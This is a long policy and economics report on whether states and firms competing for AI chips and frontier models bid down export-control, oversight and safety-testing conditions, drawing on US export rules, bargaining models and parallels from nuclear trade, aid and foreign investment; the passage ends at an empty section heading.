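# Do states and firms competing for advanced AI bid down its safeguard conditions?

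## What safeguard conditions are and who sets them

Safeguard conditions are the security, end-use and oversight requirements that governments and companies attach to access to advanced artificial intelligence. Access covers both compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) and the use of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). A state or firm that controls access is a supplier, and one that wants it is a recipient. In a typical bargain of the mid-2020s, the suppliers are an American chip maker and the US government, and the recipients are a foreign government and its favoured AI company. The licence or contract between them sets out who may use the chips, for what purpose, and who may inspect.

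Allied states compete with one another for this access, and so do companies. A government afraid of losing an allocation of chips to a neighbour might drop its demand to test the models that run on them. A supplier afraid of losing a customer to a Chinese competitor might stop asking for inspections. Either move would be bidding down, which means weakening a condition because a rival offers to do without it. Bidding down becomes a race to the bottom when it leaves everyone with weaker rules than they would have chosen together. It is hard to establish whether any of this happens, because conditions also weaken for reasons unrelated to competition. The evidence comes from eight cases, three in older fields (foreign investment, armed drones, civil nuclear trade) and five in AI between 2024 and 2026.

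### Why chips and models are scarce

One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A product such as Nvidia's H100 needs a processor from the most advanced production lines, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging process that joins the two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, calculates that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of that packaging and memory, by value, in 2025. Even a newcomer with plenty of money would therefore find most of the supply already taken.

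Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). IFP, a think tank that opposes selling advanced chips to China, describes worsening order backlogs for Nvidia's newest chips even at the big American cloud companies.

Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

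Frontier models are scarce for other reasons. Training one takes many chips, and so does running it for millions of users, though copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Developers can also hold a model back or offer it only to chosen customers, as Anthropic has with its Claude Mythos models. In the database of notable models that Poleg charts, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

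None of this gives the US government control by itself, since the factories are in Taiwan and many of the buyers are in third countries. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between the activities of companies headquartered in a country and those on its soil. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Switzerland hosts one; Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither connection amounts to government control, but each gives a government something to regulate. Recipients mostly have territory, power supply and money to bargain with, while the United States has the chip designers' headquarters and an export law with unusual reach.

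### How an export licence works

That law is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces. Its foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. A chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre can therefore need US government permission. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for AI chips when it rewrote much else in November 2026.

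An exporter has to check the chip's performance, its destination and its buyer. BIS controls chips above a set performance level and the servers that contain them. It also sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 holds the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), while Group A:5 is for close partners. Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips go to a third country. BIS restated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

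If the answers point to a licence, the exporter applies and BIS decides under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", nearly every application fails, while under "case-by-case" review BIS may approve an export with conditions. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Under its conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its customers so that no barred party uses the chips remotely.

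Some shipments don't need a licence application. A licence exception covers listed goods going to listed places. Under the validated end-user programme, BIS vets a data centre operator once instead of reviewing each shipment, and exporters can then ship to it under a general authorisation. When BIS opened the programme to data centres in 2024, it also wanted the host country to assure the US government that the technology would be safe, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. Take-up was poor, and a year later Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, could find no operator in the Gulf with this status. Chavez suggested that governments preferred tailor-made deals or that the requirements were too strict.

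A Chinese company barred from buying chips could still rent time on them in someone else's data centre, so BIS made its newest change, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will supply companies from D:5 countries or Macau with a "significant" amount of compute. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, which is about 760 H100s on that chip's published specification, far fewer than the 100,000 or more chips that some campuses plan for. An operator that takes on such customers after buying the chips has to apply for a licence itself.

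### Supplier conditions

A supplier condition is a requirement that the supplier places on the recipient. The most familiar is a ban on resale, which guards against diversion, meaning the transfer of chips, or remote access to them, to a party that isn't allowed to have them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips) to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all China's AI compute. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, put the flow at over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by power draw. Smuggling is hard to measure because people try to hide it, and Epoch AI's wide range reflects that uncertainty.

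When a resale ban fails, the harm spreads well beyond the buyer and seller. BIS fears that advanced AI in the wrong hands could lead to better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disruption of networks and disinformation, among other harms. Japan or the Philippines would face a stronger Chinese military even if they had no part in the deal. Honest buyers in neighbouring countries are harmed too. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. In November 2026 BIS imposed a new licence requirement on Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, and it also applies to law-abiding Malaysian firms.

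Another supplier condition is the removal of Chinese equipment from the recipient's networks. The worry is that insiders, such as staff, or hardware within the network could give an outsider access to the chips or to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If someone copies the weights, the developer loses its investment, and everyone else loses whatever protection came from the developer's control over who used the model. The best-known example is G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which took Huawei equipment out of its systems around the time of its 2024 partnership with Microsoft. Chavez classes this as a voluntary step rather than a term of the agreement. On that classification, G42 could put the equipment back without weakening any written condition.

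The third example is reporting on who uses the chips, which makes it possible to check the other conditions. Chavez expected the licences for large Gulf projects to require logs, audits and a US right of inspection. In the five countries newly subject to licensing, US-headquartered companies can receive chips without a licence only if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Without reports, a supplier learns of a breach late, often from journalists or trade statistics. By then its main remedy is to cut off a customer that already has billions of dollars of equipment running.

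Companies as well as governments set supplier conditions. Microsoft and G42 negotiated the contract for their partnership with input from both governments. It provides for a joint compliance committee, financial penalties and arbitration in London, but neither company has published the text. Companies have an even larger role in setting conditions for frontier models. The November 2026 rule removed the export category for model weights that BIS had created in January 2025, so the developer primarily sets the terms on which a foreign customer gets a model.

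### Recipient conditions

Safeguard conditions can also include recipient conditions, which are requirements that the recipient places on the supplier, usually to protect its own public or independence.

One safeguard condition is testing by a national safety institute. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and in the autumn of 2024 it and its American counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The testers check whether a model can help with biological weapons, hacking and the like. If the testing lapses, the first people harmed by a missed danger may well live in the recipient country, but the model is sold worldwide, so countries without an institute lose a check they did not fund. The British arrangement began as voluntary, which makes it easy for a developer to withhold a model and awkward for a government to complain, particularly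 one that badly wants access.

The second example is local AI law, such as the European Union's AI Act (2024). Since August 2025, developers that put general-purpose models on the European market have had to document them, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to include those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. If the EU waived these duties, Europeans would bear most of the harm, but some would reach people elsewhere, because a model stolen from a badly secured server could be used anywhere.

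Limits on the supplier's access to the recipient's systems protect the recipient's own data and services. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities to demand data from American providers even when the data is stored abroad, and a provider can also switch a service off. Chavez points to "sovereign cloud" projects in Europe as a response. France's Bleu offers Microsoft services, and T-Systems in Germany works with Google Cloud, under arrangements that keep the infrastructure within local jurisdiction and give the local side a share in governing it. When such a limit fails, almost all of the harm falls on the recipient, for example through the loss of government secrets or hospital records. Other allies therefore have little reason to object if a country trades this protection for faster access to chips, though they have much more reason to object if it trades away a resale ban.

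### How to tell whether competition weakened a condition

For each case, the first question is whether a condition weakened at all, on paper or in enforcement. The two can differ for a long time. In January 2025 BIS wrote a worldwide licence requirement for top AI chips into its regulations, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it went on enforcing older requirements that the rule had absorbed. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS rescinded it, saying the rule had "never been enforced". Anyone who compared only the texts would date the loosening 18 months late, to the same day BIS tightened the terms for five countries.

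Fewer inspections, fewer prosecutions or quicker approvals are evidence of weaker enforcement, but a rise in chip smuggling alone is not, because Chinese buyers may be paying more while officials look as hard as ever. Unpublished contracts are the hardest to judge, and some can't be judged by anyone outside the deal.

Where a condition did weaken, four causes could explain it, and each leaves different traces:

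- Recipients may be rivals. A country drops its own demand for testing, say, because a neighbour has offered to host the same data centre without one. The concession should come soon after the rival's offer, and recipients could prevent it by agreeing on a minimum among themselves.
- Suppliers may be rivals. Here the recipient has somewhere else to go, and the supplier relaxes its terms to keep the business. Chavez warns that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu offer simpler terms and do not wait for American decisions. That claim needs checking against what the rival can deliver, and Huawei's 4% suggests that for chips the threat is often weaker than the talk. The remedy is an agreement among suppliers, which is hard when one of them is China.
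- The supplier may have changed its own priorities, for example after an election that brings in a government keener on exports or investment. The loosening should then reach recipients who had no better offer and made no new threat. An agreement among recipients would do nothing about it. Legislators or voters in the supplier's country might.
- Security may have improved enough to make the condition unnecessary. There should be a record of it from before the change, such as clean audits or a working national system of export control, and the condition should return if the record worsens. This needs no remedy.

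Officials' stated reasons seldom show which of these explanations is right. When BIS eased restrictions on chip exports to the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, its Federal Register notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), cited the country's export controls, which would count as better security. It also cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its investments there of more than $1 trillion, which would not. The timing of a change and the terms similar recipients got in the same months are usually better evidence.

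## When competition for access lowers conditions and when it raises them

Competition for access can make safeguard conditions stricter as well as weaker, depending largely on who sets them and what else the rivals can offer. A government that gives up model testing for fear of losing chips to a neighbour may, in the same negotiation, accept more inspections than it would have without a rival. A small example illustrates most of this logic. Its numbers are invented and show only the direction in which each kind of pressure pushes.

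### Two recipients and one allocation

Suppose a supplier has one allocation of chips and two countries want it. Access is worth 100 to each, and the loser gets nothing. The supplier can attach up to 10 units of conditions, such as inspections, usage logs or the removal of Chinese equipment. Each unit reduces the value of access to the recipient by 6, through expense, delay or lost independence.

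When two recipients can offer nothing except compliance, competition between them raises the supplier's conditions to the maximum. If one offers 3 units of compliance, the other will offer 4, because winning at a cost of 24 is better than losing. The bidding continues until both offer all 10 units, which costs the winner 60 and still leaves it 40 ahead. The supplier then has to choose between two identical offers on some other ground.

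Now suppose the recipients can offer payment as well as accept conditions. Payment in a chip deal is seldom cash. It can be investment in the supplier's country, orders for its other products, or diplomatic support. Neither rival will give up more than 100, and an offer well short of 100 will lose to the other rival's, so the winner gives up 100 in total. The winner doesn't care how the 100 is split between conditions and payment, so the supplier can choose the split.

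A supplier that values each unit of conditions at 8 takes all 10 units, which use up 60 of the recipient's 100, and the remaining 40 as payment. This package is worth 120 to the supplier, against 100 for payment alone. A supplier that values each unit at 4 takes no conditions and a payment of 100, because 10 units and a payment of 40 would be worth only 80 to it. A supplier prefers conditions to payment when it values a unit at more than 6, which is what the unit costs the recipient.

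Both suppliers bargain equally hard. The one that values conditions at 4 takes everything the recipient is willing to give, but in money. Someone who saw only the published conditions might think that rivals had bid them down, when the supplier had traded them for money.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger 2026) describes the same trade-off in a general model. Its "hegemon" is a country such as the United States or China that can threaten to cut others off from things they need. It can demand payments, political concessions or changes in whom the target buys from, up to the point where complying would leave the target as badly off as losing access. Because of this limit, the hegemon has to trade one demand off against another. If that is right, a demand that a Gulf state invest in American factories draws on the same 100 as a demand for inspections.

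The bidding also depends on scarcity. If there are two allocations for two countries, neither has to outbid the other. The supplier can then get strict terms only if the recipients believe it would rather leave chips unsold than accept weaker ones. When demand exceeds supply, as it did in 2026, refusing a customer costs the supplier little because another is waiting.

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) suggests that the example may understate the pressure. In the auction it analyses, a losing buyer is worse off than if nobody had won, because a rival now has the object. If losing to a neighbour would leave a country 30 worse off, it will accept a burden of up to 130 to win something worth 100 to it. The seller can use that fear when it designs the sale.

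### A rival supplier

Now suppose a second supplier's offer would leave the recipient with a gain of 80. This is the recipient's outside option, or what it can get elsewhere if it refuses the original supplier's terms. The recipient will now give up at most 20 to deal with the original supplier, which is enough for about 3.3 units of conditions instead of 10. If the original supplier values a unit at 8, it takes the 3.3 units. If it values a unit at 4, it still takes no conditions, and its payment drops from 100 to 20.

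A weaker rival might not affect the conditions. If the recipient's outside option is worth 30, it will bear 70, which covers all 10 units of conditions and a payment of 10. The supplier that values a unit at 8 loses 30 in payments but keeps all its conditions. It gives up conditions only once the outside option is worth more than 40. Payments should therefore fall before conditions do, at least where the supplier cares about the conditions.

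*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two rival hegemons. "Boundary" countries, which can buy from both, gain from the rivalry because each hegemon's offer limits what the other can demand. "Allied" countries can use only one hegemon's goods, so their outside option is zero.

When a hegemon's goods and its rival's are close substitutes, the hegemon can also gain by restricting what it sells to the rival, even at some cost to its own industry, because the rival then has less to offer everyone else. In the example, a supplier that reduced the outside option from 80 to 40 could ask for all 10 units again. American export controls on China may have some of this effect, whatever their purpose. Epoch AI forecasts much lower output for Huawei if it cannot buy foreign memory. The model doesn't cover a bidding war, though, because each hegemon writes its contract taking the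 other's as fixed and so cannot cut its terms in reply.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* finds that a hegemon's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply of an input. The first alternative supply therefore weakens the hegemon the most, so Huawei's 4% might matter more than its size suggests. But an output that small could equip only a few large campuses, and Chinese companies want the same chips. One or two recipients could credibly threaten to buy from Huawei at the same time, but not ten.

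Nuclear trade is the closest historical parallel. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that when many countries sell reactors and fuel technology, buyers can play them off against one another to get better prices and looser terms of use. This happens even when a buyer negotiates with a single seller, because the seller knows the buyer has alternatives. Great powers can stop it by organising the suppliers into a cartel with common rules, which is easier when rivalry between the great powers is mild.

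Gheorghe's evidence is that seven of the ten states that ever acquired nuclear weapons did so between 1945 and 1974, before the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricted sales. Two more did so from 1975 to 1990, and one from 1991 to 2014. The trend fits the theory, but less strongly if the United States and Britain are excluded from the first seven, since Gheorghe does not list either among the states whose programmes the nuclear market helped. Without them, the rate falls from one new nuclear state every six years before 1975 to one every eight years from 1975 to 1990. The larger slowdown came after 1990, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and much else had changed.

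Lending lets us measure this more directly, since the World Bank attaches policy conditions to its loans and China mostly doesn't. Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that borrowers received 15% fewer World Bank conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. Clarke and Dolan (2020) found no effect of Chinese aid on how strict the conditions were.

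McLean, in *Negotiating over Transparency*, reconciles them by proposing that an outside option should help only borrowers that could credibly switch to it. McLean measures credibility by how much Chinese aid a country already receives and how closely its foreign policy matches China's. Countries that scored high on these measures accepted fewer conditions overall, and fewer in politically sensitive areas such as court reform and government transparency. These are correlations, and the Bank might have gone easier on such countries for other reasons.

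McLean's argument also applies to which conditions disappear, because a government will fight hardest against those that hurt it most. In the example, all ten conditions were equally burdensome. Suppose instead that five impose a burden of 2 each on the recipient and the other five impose 10 each, so that the total is still 60. A recipient that will bear only 20 can accept all five light conditions and one heavy one. Six of the ten conditions survive, but four of the five that the recipient minded have gone, so counting conditions before and after would miss most of the damage.

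### The recipient's own conditions

Competition among recipients has the opposite effect on the conditions they place on the supplier. Suppose each recipient country wants five safety audits of the supplier's models, each worth 4 to the country and costing the supplier 3. The two sides together gain from all five audits, which bring 20 in benefits at a cost of 15.

If the rival countries cannot pay, the supplier will favour whichever asks for fewer audits. One drops an audit, the other drops two, and soon neither asks for any. Each has given up 20 for a chance at a prize worth 100, which makes sense for each alone. But neither is more likely to win than when both insisted on five audits, so this is a race to the bottom in the full sense. They could stop it by agreeing to insist on all five, provided the supplier still wanted to sell.

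Competing countries that can pay the supplier keep the audits, because each audit is worth 4 to the country and costs the supplier only 3. A country that pays the supplier 3 to keep an audit is therefore 1 better off than if it had dropped it. Access with all five audits is worth 120, so the winner offers a payment of 120. The supplier spends 15 on audits and nets 105, more than the 100 it would get from a bid without audits. Richer recipients should therefore keep their safeguards more often than poorer ones that want access just as much. A rule against such payments, meant to prevent corruption, could cause the public to lose the audits.

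*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. The developer may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full value that its investment creates for others. Competition among the downstream firms tends to raise their own safety investment above the level that would maximise the industry's profits. So competition doesn't erode every kind of safety spending, but a firm may spend too little on safety when others benefit without paying for it.

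All this assumes that the bidder counts the benefit of the audits, which a company might not. If a data centre operator values an audit at 1, because the public and not the company gains from safer models, it will drop the audit even when it could easily pay its cost of 3. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) finds that private firms consider the wider consequences of giving in less than their governments do, which is one advantage for a great power of pressuring firms directly.

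### Outsiders, broken promises and equal treatment

People outside the deal can lose from it. Suppose each unit of conditions, which the supplier in the earlier example values at 4, also spares a third country harm worth 5, perhaps by keeping chips from a hostile army. All 10 units are then worth 90 to the supplier and the third country together and cost the recipient 60. The supplier still agrees to drop them for a payment because it counts only its own 40. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, targets likewise weigh only their private costs when they accept a hegemon's demands. The outcome is inefficient for the world, though the hegemon's demands can correct some harms.

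The third country could pay the supplier to keep the conditions. The supplier gets 100 without them and 80 with them, so any payment above 20 would change its choice, and the third country would gain by paying anything up to 50. Jehiel and colleagues show that a seller can collect money from parties that never receive the object, and that it earns the most by not selling at all when a sale would harm others much more than the buyers value the object. Their motivating example was Ukraine, which agreed to give up the nuclear arsenal it inherited from the Soviet Union and received large payments from the United States and Russia. In another of their cases, China agreed not to sell certain missiles to Arab countries, and the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China.

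Their model has a single object and a seller that can commit to its procedure, which suits an arsenal better than a stream of chip shipments. When a dozen countries would each suffer a little from diversion, each may also wait for another to pay. Levine and Smith (1995), in *The arms trade and arms control*, consider a different remedy for a market with few suppliers and many buyers worried about their neighbours. A cartel of suppliers would tax arms exports and pass the proceeds to the recipients. In the example, suppliers would in effect pay recipients to accept limits, making a rival's offer less tempting.

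Another difficulty is that rivals can promise anything if nobody can check their promises. Both will offer all 10 units, so the supplier learns nothing from the offers. Suppose the winner then ignores the conditions. It keeps the full 100 if the supplier never finds out, and loses everything if the supplier finds out and cuts it off. Honest compliance would leave it with 40, so cheating has the higher expected return when the chance of detection is below 60%.

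A rival supplier makes this worse. The recipient with an outside option of 80 accepted 3.3 units, which left it with exactly 80. If it cheats without detection it has 100, and if the supplier cuts it off it goes to the rival and has 80 again, so it can't lose by cheating. In practice a country with a campus full of Nvidia servers can't switch suppliers quickly, so the threat of a cutoff keeps some of its force. Competition between suppliers can still undermine enforcement of whatever conditions remain. Gheorghe adds that a supplier may choose to ignore possible diversion to military use, since doing so can decide who wins a nuclear contract. In McLean's review of research on aid, donors enforced their conditions better once recipients could no longer turn to the Soviet Union.

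Verification is weak in the chip trade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to build checks into chips, says that American export controls assume an ability to verify end use after a sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide neither. Access to a frontier model is easier to police in one respect, because the developer can switch it off, while a chip maker cannot take back a chip. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of AI export controls and cyber security, says that states may have to accept limits on technology cooperation with China, among other conditions, to keep their access to models. The supplier could then raise its demands after the recipient has come to depend on the models.

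Equal-treatment clauses entitle a recipient to any better conditions that a comparable recipient gets later. The United Arab Emirates has one in its civil nuclear agreement with the United States. In the example, suppose the supplier values each unit of conditions at 8 and has already sold to one country with all 10 units and such a clause. A second country, with an outside option of 80, will accept only 3.3 units. The supplier would gain conditions worth about 27 from the new sale, but under the clause it would lose 6.7 units from the first country, worth about 53, so it should refuse.

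The clause has therefore protected the strict terms. If the supplier makes the sale anyway, for the sake of a military base or an election, the conditions fall in both countries at once. So equal-treatment clauses should make concessions rarer and larger. They may also help a supplier get strict terms from its first customers, who would otherwise worry that later ones will get easier terms. Jehiel and colleagues cite McAfee and Schwartz (1994), who argued that a supplier finds it especially hard to make commitments to one customer about how it will deal with others.

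### What to look for in the cases

The table sets out what the example predicts when one thing changes and the rest stays the same.

| What changes | Supplier conditions | Payments to the supplier | Recipient conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access becomes scarcer | Stricter | Higher | Weaker, unless recipients can pay to keep them |
| Recipients become able to pay | Weaker only if the supplier values them below their cost to the recipient | Higher | Stronger, if they are worth more to the recipient than they cost the supplier |
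| A rival supplier makes a credible offer | Weaker once the offer is good enough, with the costliest going first | Lower | Likelier to survive |
| The supplier comes to value conditions less | Weaker, even for recipients with no alternative | Higher | Little change |

Payments are the most useful evidence of whether a rival caused a supplier to loosen its conditions. If it did, the supplier should also be getting less from the recipient in other ways. If investment pledges and orders rise while conditions fall, the supplier has more likely traded one for the other. The record of audits and enforcement still matters, because better security in the recipient country could also lead a supplier to value conditions less.

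Where nobody can check compliance, the written terms of a deal will probably stay strict while enforcement loosens through missed inspections and unpunished breaches, especially for recipients that could turn to another supplier. Equal-treatment clauses make countries harder to compare because they can extend a concession that one recipient won by having an alternative supplier to others that had none. To outsiders, this looks the same as the supplier deciding on its own to loosen its conditions. The order of events may distinguish the two explanations if the recipient with the alternative got its looser terms first.

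## Competition for foreign investment

Governments competed for foreign factories long before they competed for chips, and economists have had decades to measure how this affected taxes, labour standards and environmental rules. A government that wants a factory is in much the same position as a recipient of AI, because it wants something a company can take elsewhere and might give up its own rules to get it.

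### The dilemma and the reply

Suppose a company plans two factories, each worth 50 to the country that gets it, and two similar countries want them. Each country has a pollution limit worth 20 to its residents, and the company would rather build where there is no limit. If both countries keep their limits, or both drop them, each gets one factory.

| | B keeps its limit | B drops its limit |
|---|---|---|
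| **A keeps its limit** | 70 each | A has 20, B has 100 |
| **A drops its limit** | A has 100, B has 20 | 50 each |

Country A gains 30 by dropping its limit, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both drop their limits and end up with 50 each, when they could have had 70 each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the original argument for expecting a race to the bottom. But if the limit were worth more than 50 to residents, neither country would drop it.

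The economist Wallace Oates warned in 1972 that competition for business could leave local services short of money. A later model was more favourable to competition. *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) modelled local governments that set a tax on capital and a pollution standard to attract investment and raise wages. If a town's residents are all alike and decide by majority vote, they choose no tax on capital and a pollution standard that is also best for society.

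The towns face no dilemma because they gain almost nothing by attracting more capital. Each town is too small to affect what capital earns elsewhere, so one more machine adds about as much to the town's output as its owner must be paid to bring it there. A looser pollution limit raises wages, but the people who earn those wages also breathe the air, so they stop loosening the limit when the harm outweighs the gain.

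The result does not hold if the town taxes capital, as most governments do. Suppose that loosening the limit would raise wages by 10 and harm residents by 12. A town that does not tax capital would keep the limit. If the looser limit also attracts machines that bring in 5 in tax, a town that taxes capital gains 15, which exceeds the harm of 12, so it loosens the limit. Another town loses that 5 in tax, so the country as a whole is 2 worse off.

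The model also requires that pollution stay where it is produced and that investment come in small amounts. A single factory that transforms a region, or a large data centre campus, is more like the prize in the table.

### Taxes and labour standards

The clearest sign of a race to the bottom is in corporate tax. Across the countries in the international tax talks run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the average statutory rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026*. It then levelled off, at 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026.

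Corporate tax revenue did not fall along with tax rates. Low-income countries collected 0.8% of GDP in corporate tax in 2000 and 3.1% in 2023, close to the 3.6% average in high-income countries. Revenue can rise despite a rate cut if governments tax a larger share of profits or if profits grow. Revenue might have risen further without the competition, but judging only by the headline rate would overestimate the damage.

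Official tax rates can also understate competition for investment. *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011) cites research finding that Latin American and African countries competed through tax holidays, which don't change the official rate. It also reports some evidence that a tax cut in one rich country leads to tax cuts in others.

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that when other countries' labour standards fall, a country's own standards fall too. The link is stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, and strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

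The 2011 draft covers 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. It uses an index of 37 kinds of violation of collective rights, such as the right to strike, which separates gaps in the law from breaches in practice. Laws and practices both deteriorated over the period, practices faster. For each country, Davies and Vadlamannati calculated the average standard in all other countries, weighted by the size of their economies. A one-point fall in that average was associated with a 0.41-point fall in the country's own standards, and a one-standard-deviation fall with a 3.8% fall.

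With this weighting, the effect was statistically significant for practices but not for laws. Countries that ratified the main international conventions on unions and collective bargaining afterwards had better laws but worse practices. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that governments "put on a good face" in their laws and ignore violations, though some may be unable to enforce the laws they pass.

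A check in the draft casts doubt on the size of the effect, and perhaps on its existence. When the analysis allows for whatever was particular to each year, instead of assuming a steady trend, the relationship reverses and becomes implausibly large. The draft attributes this to bias in the method, because a country with high standards is left out of its own comparison average, which makes that average look low. This bias is real, but the average of the other countries is nearly the same for almost every country in a given year, so the main estimate depends heavily on movements that all countries shared. A debt crisis or stricter reporting of violations could produce such movements without any competition. However, countries with low and high standards had similar trends, yet the effect was much larger where standards were low, which supports the draft's interpretation.

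By contrast, Im and McLaren (2021) found no strong evidence in preliminary empirical work that globalisation affected labour standards. In their theory, developed in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, trade makes countries richer, and richer countries want better standards, but the arrival of more competitors can then push standards down or up, depending on who the competitors are.

Economists also disagree about whether weak labour standards attract investment. Davies and Vadlamannati point out that a race to the bottom requires only that politicians believe they do.

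### Investment treaties

A bilateral investment treaty is an agreement between two countries that protects each one's investors in the other. Investors can usually take a dispute to international arbitrators instead of the local courts. The host country gives up some freedom to tax, regulate or nationalise, because the arbitrators can review almost any change of law that hurts the investor.

Developing countries resisted strong protections for foreign investors when they acted together. In 1962 the UN General Assembly called only for "appropriate" compensation when a state seized foreign property, which was less than the full and prompt payment the United States demanded. But many of the same governments, acting individually, signed treaties that gave investors more protection than that older standard. Governments rarely signed more than twenty new treaties a year before the mid-1980s, but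 they signed an average of over a hundred a year in the 1990s.

Elkins, Guzman and Simmons (2006), in *Competing for Capital*, tested whether competition among host countries explained the spread of bilateral investment treaties. They followed about 6,800 pairs of countries from 1958 to 2000 and estimated how soon each pair signed a treaty. They measured competition in three ways: whether countries sold to the same markets, exported the same products, or had similar infrastructure and education. On all three measures, a host signed sooner when its competitors already had more treaties. By the late 1990s, a country whose closest competitors averaged fifteen treaties was almost 20 percentage points more likely to have signed than one whose competitors had none.

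In a second test, countries that depended on mining and oil exports signed treaties more slowly, as the competition theory predicts. Hosts should feel the most competition in light manufacturing, because a shoe factory can go almost anywhere. Investors' home governments should have wanted treaties most in mining and oil, where a company can't move its investment once it has dug the mine or well. The result therefore helps to rule out the idea that those governments drove the whole process.

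Outside pressure also influenced which countries signed investment treaties. Countries drawing on International Monetary Fund credit signed them at a rate about 40% higher than others. Competition cannot easily explain some of the later treaties between very poor countries, which had little capital to invest in each other.

Caribbean countries failed to keep a common front on investment treaties. Members of the regional bloc CARICOM agreed on guidelines under which they would keep the right to nationalise property and decide the compensation. Yet between 1987 and 1994 Jamaica, a member, signed treaties with Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy and the United States, among others, on terms that conflicted with the guidelines. Elkins and colleagues found the core terms so uniform across treaties that they describe host countries as "price-takers", able only to accept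 the standard treaty or go without.

It was unclear whether host countries gained from signing investment treaties. Studies at the time disagreed about whether the treaties attracted investment, and the advantage of signing disappears if every competitor signs.

### Rules that spread upward

Competition can also make rules stricter, which the political scientist David Vogel called the "California effect" in the 1990s, after the state's limits on car exhaust. US law lets California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and carmakers will not give up a market that size. Once they have paid to meet the stricter limit, they have less reason to oppose it elsewhere and some reason to want their competitors to meet it too. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards towards California's.

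This works for rules about a product, which apply wherever the factory is. A limit on car exhaust, for example, binds a carmaker in Japan that wants to sell in Los Angeles. The race to the bottom is a theory about rules on production, such as a limit on smoke from the car factory. These rules bind only factories inside the border, so a company can avoid them by moving.

Davies and Vadlamannati review studies of environmental policy more broadly, which tend to find governments responding to one another in ways consistent with a race. Most of these studies cover American states or rich countries because data on other places are lacking. A race to the top would also produce a positive link between neighbours' rules, so the link alone does not show a race to the bottom unless the rules also became looser. One of the few studies to include developing countries found that rich countries' decisions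 to join environmental treaties influenced all countries, while developing countries' decisions influenced only other developing countries. That pattern is closer to Vogel's account.

### The global minimum tax as a common floor

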